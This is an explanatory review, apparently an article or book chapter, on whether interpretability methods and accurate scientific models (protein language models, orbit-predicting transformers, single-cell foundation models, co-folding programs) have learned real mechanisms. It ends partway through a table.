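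They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what is known about each protein, including which amino acids belong to a binding site or other functional region. The comparison used 433 such concepts. For each pair of a feature and a concept, Simon and Zou calculated an F1 score from the precision P, the share of the feature's active positions that carry the label, and the recall R, the share of labelled cases that the feature finds:

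F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One feature was active at two positions in each region labelled "tyrosine recombinase", a type of enzyme. Its precision was perfect, but the regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score would have been 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable for a feature that marks a key position, but it is generous.

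In the best layer, 2,548 features had an F1 score above 0.5 for some concept, and the matches also held in 25,000 other proteins. No layer had more than 46 neurons that reached that score. The gap is partly due to the autoencoder having 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. At best, about 25 per cent of the features matched a concept, compared with 14 per cent of the neurons. The range of concepts is a fairer measure, and the features matched 143 concepts while the neurons matched 15.

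Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of these features, which a probe alone can't show. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine. Three of the features were active on such repeats, and when the researchers increased their activation at one glycine, the model also predicted glycine with a higher probability three positions later. Increasing features that marked glycine in general affected only the position where the increase was made.

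Fewer than 20 per cent of the features matched any Swiss-Prot concept. The rest may be meaningless, or they may correspond to biology missing from the database. Gaps are likely because finding these patterns by experiment is slow. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database of short functional motifs listed only about 350 of them in 2025.

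Even a feature that matches a known annotation can expose a gap in a database. One feature marked an amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box, and it was strongly active in a protein with no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, did list a Nudix motif for that protein, so the feature had exposed an omission in Swiss-Prot but not new biology. A second feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar compound. That could be new, but Simon and Zou say it needs further validation.

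*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how well nanobodies (small antibody fragments) withstand heat. Some of the model's internal features marked amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies, while others marked candidates that nobody had characterised. Experts still had to work out by hand what each feature meant.

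### From features to steps

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, but not how the features in one layer produce those in the next. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, address this with a method called ProtoMech. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict what part of a layer will output instead of rebuilding its activity. If a<sub>k</sub> lists the feature strengths at layer k, the predicted output of layer ℓ is

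ŷ<sub>ℓ</sub> = W<sub>1→ℓ</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2→ℓ</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + W<sub>ℓ→ℓ</sub>a<sub>ℓ</sub> + b<sub>ℓ</sub>

Each W is a table of fitted weights through which features in early layers can contribute directly to later layers. The researchers replaced the originals with these predictions in the same small ESM-2 model and measured how much of its performance remained. They also searched for small sets of features, called circuits, that could account for most of the model's performance on a particular task.

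| Task | Original model | All features | Small circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising protein families (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.73, with about 150 features |
| Predicting the effects of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38, with about 167 features |

The full set of features kept 89 and 82 per cent of the original performance on the two tasks, and the circuits kept 79 and 74 per cent with less than 1 per cent of the features.

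One circuit recognises kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. A feature in layer 1 responds to the amino acid arginine and feeds one in layer 3 that responds to a three-letter motif in the enzyme's active site. By layer 5, features respond to the pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate.

Another circuit suggests why mutations help or harm GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. A mutation at position 43 that ruins the protein's function switched off two features and weakened a third feature for contacts between water-repelling amino acids. A helpful mutation at position 24 switched on a feature for amino acids that face inwards. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the new, bulkier amino acid packs the core more tightly, stabilizing the protein. Biologists could test this by measuring the mutant's stability.

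These circuits leave out ESM-2's attention heads, which move information between positions in the chain. The researchers kept the heads' original outputs, and performance fell substantially when they tried to replace those too. The transcoders have about 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the model they explain, so they are not a compact description of it.

The researchers also used the circuits to design new protein variants, which scored better than those designed with simpler methods in most comparisons. But another neural network scored the designs, so these results don't show how the proteins would behave in a laboratory. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* has since extended the approach to a model that generates proteins.

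The AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech, which developed ProtoMech, calls such models "digital microscopes" but acknowledges that current biological knowledge limits which features people can label. The motifs in its case studies were already known. Known motifs are useful for testing the instrument, like the lettered grid in microscopy, but recognising a feature that isn't in the textbooks is harder.

### Interpretable features in random networks

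An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe each one from examples. They then test how well the description predicts where the feature is active. A high score seems to show that the feature means something.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language. In many cases, especially among the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

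The structure probably comes from the text. Even a random network responds consistently to a given word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. When the researchers replaced the words with fresh noise each time, the scores fell to about chance. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

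Simon and Zou's protein results pass a similar test. When they shuffled ESM-2's parameters, the autoencoders still found hundreds of features for single amino acids, but none for the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot. Their test was more demanding because a binding site, unlike a single amino acid, usually depends on the surrounding sequence.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders could recover features that were already known. They created artificial activity from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave it to four leading designs. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

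The researchers then returned to real language models and fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones.

Shuffling ESM-2's parameters does not rule out this problem, because it randomises the protein model, not the autoencoder. Fitting autoencoders with a random dictionary to the unshuffled ESM-2 would show how many of the 143 concepts depend on learning the right dictionary. The failure to find rare features is also a concern for discovering new biology, since common patterns are more likely to be known already.

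### Replacing part of a network with a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data or reproduces what a network computes. A typical program combines variables, constants and operations at random, keeps the formulas that fit well, and mixes and alters them to make new candidates. A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so the program must weigh accuracy against length. One method scores each formula by how much it reduces the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity.

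Suppose formulas of complexity 5, 9 and 12 have errors of 0.40, 0.020 and 0.019. The second formula's improvement over the first scores ln(0.40/0.020)/4 = 0.75. The third's improvement over the second scores only ln(0.020/0.019)/3 = 0.02, so the program selects the second.

The number of possible formulas grows so quickly that a direct search is often impractical. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, use a neural network to break the problem into smaller ones. For example, if a law combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means checking 10<sup>18</sup> pairs. Once a network has learned the two functions separately, each can be searched for on its own, which means checking two billion formulas in total.

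Their method has four steps:

1. Build a network whose parts match the presumed structure of the problem. For moving particles, one part computes a "message" for each pair of particles, the messages to each particle are added up, and another part turns the total into an acceleration.
2. Fit the whole network to data.
3. Use symbolic regression to find a formula for each part.
4. Put the formulas in place of the parts and refit their constants to the data.

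In physics, the message between two particles should correspond to a force. Cranmer and colleagues checked this with simulated particles that obeyed known laws. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the messages that the true forces explain, for particles moving in two dimensions.

| Force | Messages of 100 numbers | Messages of 2 numbers | Messages of 100 numbers, with a sparsity penalty |
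|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with distance (1/r) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Falls with distance squared (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a limit on the messages, the researchers could not read the forces from them. With one, they usually could, although the sparsity penalty failed for electric charges. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, symbolic regression turned one of the message's numbers into

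(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m<sub>2</sub> / r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes. Dividing a distance by r³ gives a force that falls with r², as it should. The formula mixes Δx and Δy because the network was free to choose its own axes.

### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. They wanted to predict the density of matter around a halo, relative to the average, from the properties of nearby halos. They used 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe.

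Symbolic regression produced a formula that nobody had used before. For halo i, with mass M<sub>i</sub>, it predicts an excess density of

δ<sub>i</sub> = C<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>i</sub> / (C<sub>2</sub> + C<sub>3</sub>M<sub>i</sub>)

where e<sub>i</sub> adds up the influence of the other halos, and heavier and closer ones count for more. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by people. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three, so it should fit somewhat better for that reason alone.

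In a second, more convincing test, the researchers hid the densest 20 per cent of halos and repeated the whole procedure, which produced a formula of the same form. The network had a lower error on the halos used for fitting, 0.063 against the formula's 0.081, but the formula generalised better to the hidden, denser halos. Its error there was 0.089, while the network's rose to 0.142.

The formula adds knowledge about how halos are arranged, but it doesn't describe a new force, since the simulation already contained the law of gravity. The check also used only simulated data, so astronomers would have to compare the formula with measurements of real galaxies to find out whether it holds outside the simulation. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why closer halos should matter more, but left other parts of the formula for later study.

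### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's Horizons service. The data covered 1980 to 2013 in half-hour steps. They used the first 30 years for fitting and the last three for checking.

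The network computed a force for each pair of bodies and predicted each body's acceleration from

a<sub>i</sub> = (sum of the forces on body i) / m<sub>i</sub>

Nobody told the program the masses m<sub>i</sub>. It adjusted them along with the network's parameters, except for the Sun's mass, which the researchers fixed at 1 as the unit for the others. The symbolic regression program then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the network's forces, and the one with the best score had the form of Newton's law:

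F = −G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> **r** / r³

Here **r** is the vector from one body to the other and r is its length. The masses fitted with the network were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The network's predicted orbits had drifted from the true ones after several months, but the formula with the refitted masses predicted orbits as accurately as Newton's law with the correct masses.

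The remaining errors have a physical explanation. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons and pull only weakly on the other planets, so their masses are hard to estimate from the orbits.

How impressive the result is depends on how much the researchers supplied in advance. They built in Newton's second law, which links force, mass and acceleration, and his third, which makes the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They also assumed that each body has a single fixed property that acts as its mass, that forces act between pairs and add up, and that only relative positions matter. During fitting, the program randomly rotated the solar system data so that the network would not favour any direction. The researchers gave the formula search the distance between the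 bodies as an input and allowed it to use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

The program still had to discover how the force depends on mass and distance, but it did not have to invent the idea of force, which was arguably the harder part of Newton's achievement. The data also relied on known laws of gravity, because Horizons computes positions from orbits that astronomers have fitted to observations using those laws. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge their assumptions and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some.

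### From the model to the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A model can predict well without containing the mechanism behind its data, and inspecting such a model won't reveal it. They cite models of planetary orbits and of gene activity in single cells as examples. They conclude that researchers should build models around reusable mechanisms from the start, instead of training a model only to predict and then hoping to extract an explanation.

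Cranmer and colleagues' experiments partly support this. Networks fitted to the same particles yielded readable forces only when the researchers had limited the messages. Lemos and colleagues went further and gave their network much of the structure of classical mechanics. Their success shows that people can read a law out of a model designed to hold one, but it provides little evidence about models trained only to predict.

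ESM-2 is a model of that second kind, and its features match binding sites that biologists had identified independently. So training for prediction alone can produce features that correspond to biology. It is less clear whether the features also represent mechanisms. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store which amino acids tend to change together in evolution, rather than the physics of proteins. A feature may mark a binding site because evolution has preserved that site, without representing how anything binds there.

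Hu and colleagues agree that a finding about a model is not yet a finding about the world, but they think it can still suggest precise hypotheses. They first ask for better evidence that the model uses the information researchers found, and of what that information does, since disabling a part can change the output for many reasons and other parts may compensate. It also helps to retrain the network or the autoencoder and check what stays the same, because independently trained autoencoders often differ in their individual features even when they capture the same broader structure of the activity.

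None of this shows that the mechanism exists outside the model. As evidence that it does, Hu and colleagues ask for predictions that researchers can test without the interpretability analysis and, where possible, without the model. The tests might use new datasets, measurements from the relevant field or experiments that change the system being studied.

This answers the objection for hypotheses, but not Posner and colleagues' worry that models trained for prediction may be a poor place to look for mechanisms. As with attribution, that depends on whether scientists find better hypotheses with the models than without them.

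Protein research already has some of the outside evidence. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared features with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, which had not been used to find the features. Proteins tended to lose more function when a mutation silenced a feature at more positions. This connects the features to real proteins, but evolution could again explain the link, because it tends to preserve the positions where mutations do most harm.

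An experiment on one of the new candidates would be more informative. Simon and Zou's feature for bacterial enzymes marks amino acids next to a suspected binding site. Biologists could change the amino acids at that site, change others elsewhere in the enzyme for comparison, and test whether only the first changes weaken the enzyme's binding to the sugar compound.

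## Testing whether an accurate model has learned the mechanism

Researchers can test whether an accurate model has learned the mechanism by changing the system in a way that was absent from the training data and checking whether the model's predictions change to match. Planetary motion is a good first test case because physicists already know the mechanism.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that explained much besides orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict positions, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law.

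In one study, researchers simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

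Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small new dataset, to output the force on the planet. If it had already been computing forces, a few examples should have been enough to train it to output them. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, but the network's force predictions at the other points were poor.

They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems. For each of five random samples of the predictions, they used symbolic regression to look for a formula linking the predicted forces to the true masses m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> and the distance r.

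| Source of the forces | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m<sub>2</sub>) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

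Only two of the five formulas contain the distance. The search could find the right law. Vafa and colleagues also ran it on the predictions of a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and that estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The search returned Newton's law for all five samples.

That comparison favours the simple program, because the transformer saw only positions, which reveal little about a planet's mass when it orbits a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses stay the same within a system, the network then only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search still returned an incorrect law, m<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>r</sup>.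 Missing masses are therefore unlikely to fully explain the failure.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the network's predictions follow no simple law, it will probably return a different odd formula for each sample. So the experiment is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but weak evidence that it had learned five other laws.

### The inductive bias probe

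Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test than checking a single quantity such as force. Their inductive bias probe tests whether a network has a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the system that produced the data. A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow several. Unlike probes that read a network's internal activity, this one uses only the network's behavior when it learns something new.

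A counter on a row of five squares shows how it works. The network sees lists of moves (left, right or stay), and the counter always starts on square 1. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state. The test has five steps:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 lists of moves according to the square on which they end.
3. Fine-tune the network on these 100 examples.
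4. Use the fine-tuned network to label new lists.
5. Return to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that keeps track of the square should give the same label to any two lists that end on the same square, whatever the labels are in that round. Let φ(x) be the state that the list x leads to, and m<sub>D</sub>(x) the label that the network gives to x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two measures are

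R-IB = P[ m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

R-IB measures how often the network gives matching labels to lists that end in the same state, here a square, and D-IB measures how often it gives different labels to lists that end on different squares. If labels match 80 per cent of the time for the same square and 70 per cent of the time for different squares, R-IB is 0.8 and D-IB is 0.3. A perfect network would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because two different squares receive the same random label half the time. Both measures are necessary, since a network that gave every list the same label would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

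Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested several network designs on the row of squares and on the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the position of all the pieces. The table compares the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary as it processes the input. The "untrained" networks started fine-tuning from random parameters.

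| Network | Squares, R-IB | Squares, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A transformer trained on millions of Othello games ranked a legal move highest 99.9 per cent of the time. But the training made it no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

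Part of the reason seems to be that different boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, so it tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. This is understandable, because it was trained only to predict the next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.

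The state of a planetary system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The researchers therefore measured how similar the network's outputs were for two orbits, and compared this with the similarity expected if the network extrapolated from the true state. The match was poor. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

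A network with a low score can still encode some information about the state. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more pieces on the Othello board, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one, so it had learned something about the board during training. The scores also depend on the set-up. Increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 100 to 500 raised the trained transformer's D-IB in Othello from 0.62 to 0.85 but lowered its R-IB from 0.70 to 0.58. Because someone has to specify the states in advance, the probe can only test a proposed world model, not discover an unknown one.

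### Two time steps or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure on orbits to three design choices.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned this only partly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's representation of its symbols had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that doesn't reliably represent a planet's distance from the sun is unlikely to find a law that depends on that distance.

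The obvious remedy was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network predicted one position from another, until the predicted path fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

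It still did not represent forces precisely, and the remaining obstacle was its memory. Under Newton's laws, if the time step Δt is short, the next position **r** follows from the last two:

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line. The acceleration **a** bends the path towards the sun, and it depends only on the current position:

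**a** = −GM**r** / r³

Here M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Earlier positions add no information, so Liu and colleagues limited the network's memory to two time steps and compared it with a network that could use 100. They used linear probes to search each network's internal activity for forces and for the geometry of the ellipse, such as its length and width. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probe.

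| Memory | Forces | Geometry of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 time steps | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 time steps | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short-memory network produced something like Newton's account, and the long-memory network produced something like Kepler's. If the researchers had tested only the long-memory network, the R² of 0.9 for forces might have looked like a success.

The long-memory network also predicted orbits more accurately, partly because noise affected it less. If each of the last two positions has an independent error of size σ, the term 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) has an error of √(4 + 1)σ, or about 2.2σ, while fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out much of the error. A scientist choosing the more accurate network would therefore have picked the one that had not learned the forces.

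These results show that design choices can determine which of two true regularities a network learns, but not that a short memory will work as a general method for finding mechanisms. The researchers chose a memory of two time steps because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they knew to probe for forces. Restricting the memory still assumes much less than Lemos and colleagues did when they recovered the law of gravity from the real solar system, because it specifies nothing about masses or about forces between pairs of bodies.

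Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving the sun the same mass in every simulated system. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in the original study, the network would need at least three positions instead of two. Two positions are enough to work out where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the sun pulls on it.

The evidence also comes from probes, so it shows that the forces are present in the network's activity, not that the network could apply them to a new task. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original transformer had failed. They speculate that a force-based model would work better in unfamiliar situations.

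To test whether a network has learned the mechanism, a simulation could give the planet a sudden push halfway round its orbit, which never happened in the training paths. Two steps later, the short-memory network would have only positions from the new orbit as input, so it should follow that orbit. The long-memory network's input would still include dozens of positions from the old ellipse, so it might keep predicting the old path.

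### Switching genes off and on

Biologists can use versions of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a single gene down or up, then measure the *expression*, or activity, of thousands of other genes. Single-cell foundation models are large neural networks trained on measurements of millions of cells, most of which had not been altered this way. If such a model has learned how genes regulate one another, it should help predict what happens when biologists switch a gene off.

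Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

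The main rival was a sum. For genes A and B it predicts

y<sub>AB</sub> = y<sub>A</sub> + y<sub>B</sub> − y<sub>0</sub>

where y<sub>0</sub> is the expression in unaltered cells. If a third gene's expression, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 at rest, 7 after activating A and 4 after activating B, the prediction for activating both is 7 + 4 − 5 = 6. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this sum.

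The sum of two genes' separate effects can't predict interactions, where activating both genes has a different effect from that sum. Knowledge of the mechanism should help in these cases. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the resting cell. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and it was even rarer for those predictions to be correct. For most measured genes, three of the models made the same prediction regardless of which genes the biologists had activated.

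For single genes missing from the training data, no deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average expression across all the altered cells in the training set. The best method was a linear model that had learned from experiments that switched genes off in a different cell line. Pretraining on large collections of single-cell measurements helped only a little. This suggests that the data limited the predictions as much as the models did, since the effects of altering genes are hard to learn from unaltered cells.

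Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes careless use of the models a less likely explanation for their results. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not remove experiments in which the CRISPR tool may have failed to affect its target.

### Why the models looked accurate

Switching off one gene leaves most others almost unchanged, so a model can score well by predicting that every gene stays near its resting level. Suppose four genes have resting levels of 1, 4, 7 and 10, and switching off a fifth changes them to 2, 4, 6 and 10. A model that predicts no change has a correlation of 0.98 with the true levels. A model that predicts 0, 4, 8 and 10 gets both changes backwards, but its correlation is still 0.95. The correlation between that model's predicted changes and the true changes is −1.

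In real data, a model can predict gene expression accurately but predict poorly how it changes when a gene is switched off. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, tested GEARS, a widely used model, on 509 genes that were never switched off in its training data. The correlation between predicted and measured expression was 0.977, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.076. Predicting the average change every time gave 0.267. Training GEARS to match the changes raised its correlation to 0.179, which was still lower than predicting the average change.

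*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 13 methods and 25 datasets. When the models predicted the effects of perturbing unseen genes, correlations between the predicted and measured expression profiles exceeded 0.95 in most datasets, but most models identified poorly which genes had changed. One exception, PerturbNet, recovered 56 per cent of the most affected genes on average. No method consistently predicted a new cell type's response from the known responses of other cell types.

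### What attention patterns follow

Some biologists had hoped to read gene regulation directly from these models. A transformer's *attention* weights set how much one part of its input, here a gene, influences how it represents another. If the weight between two genes is high, perhaps one regulates the other.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether the attention weights of the model Geneformer identify the genes that respond when others are switched off. In experiments that switched off 280 genes in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, the attention weights identified the responding genes with an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for plain correlation between the genes' expression in unaltered cells.

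Predictions based only on how much each gene's expression varies between cells had a much better AUC of 0.881, even though they ignored which gene the biologists had switched off. Genes whose expression varies a lot are presumably more likely to respond to almost anything. Adding the attention weights to simple facts like this about each gene did not improve the predictions.

Kendiukhov then disabled some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the units that compute the weights. Disabling the 50 heads whose weights best matched known regulatory links lowered the AUC from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant change. Disabling 20 heads at random lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. For this task, the model therefore did not rely on the heads that looked most like a map of gene regulation.

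The result varies by cell line. In RPE1, a line derived from the retina, attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658, but variation alone scored 0.866. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with another method. The features it extracted from Geneformer and a second model, scGPT, matched many known pathways, but few were specific to particular interventions. The models had learned which genes tend to be active together, but two genes can be active together because a third controls both.

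### Where single-cell models stand in late 2026

Whether deep learning beats simple baselines here depends partly on the measure. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, and describes the question as open.

The strongest new evidence for the models comes from *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). CellGemma, a Google DeepMind model, learned from 564 million cell profiles and then from 15,905 interventions, including drugs and genetic changes. It was trained to predict how each response differs from the average response, so it could not succeed by repeating the average. Across 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal in one measure of changes in gene expression, compared with 33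 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

The researchers also used CellGemma to look for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can target. In the laboratory, some of the tested compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. None of the tested interventions had appeared in the training data. A model that has learned the mechanism should pass this kind of test, but so could a model that relies on a new compound's similarity to one in its training data.

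The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition, shows how hard it is to prevent entrants from gaming such a test. After the first round, Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reported that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines on all measures. Entrants had also found that they could raise one of the scores by exaggerating the size of the effects they predicted.

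In the second round, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organisers supplied unaltered cells from six cell lines and a list of genes to switch off. Entrants had to predict the responses without data from any intervention in those lines. A score of 0 meant a prediction was no better than the average response, and 1 meant it matched a repeat of the real experiment. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median entry on the preliminary leaderboard scored 0.071 and the team's own entry scored 0.220 in the final. The team's entry worked mainly by transferring responses already measured in other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines, and larger learned models did not replace this approach.

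The winner, a laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.4399. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas for the result. According to the headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. The rules allowed entrants to use their own data, but the more closely a team's experiments resembled the hidden ones, the less its score tests whether a model can predict a response that nobody has measured.

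### Blocking a binding site

Structure prediction has a much better record. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. This is useful because many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. The programs could do this by representing the physical forces between atoms, or by matching the protein to similar ones in their training data and placing the molecule where molecules usually bind. For natural proteins, both methods often give the same answer.

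In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs by changing the pocket where CDK2, a kinase, binds ATP. In one version they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky side chain should fill the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with a chemically dissimilar one.

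The programs mostly kept placing ATP in the original pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways. This suggests that they relied heavily on the rest of the protein, which still looked like a kinase.

A defender of the programs could point out that they must place the molecule somewhere, because the user asked for a structure that contains it. Predicting ATP in a ruined pocket is a less serious error if the program also reports low confidence. Ignoring a few mutations is also a sensible default for a program trained on natural proteins, since related proteins often bind the same molecule despite differences in sequence. The expected answers also came from chemical reasoning, not from measurements of these particular mutants.

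The overlapping atoms are more clearly wrong, because we know without measuring that two atoms can't occupy the same space. For the other predictions, a stronger test would use mutations whose effects on binding biologists have already measured, including some that abolish it and others, equally unusual, that leave it intact. A program that represents the relevant physics should predict which ones abolish binding.

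### Choosing the change

In each of these tests, the researchers need a change for which the mechanism and a cheaper substitute lead to different predictions.

| System | Change | With the mechanism | With the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
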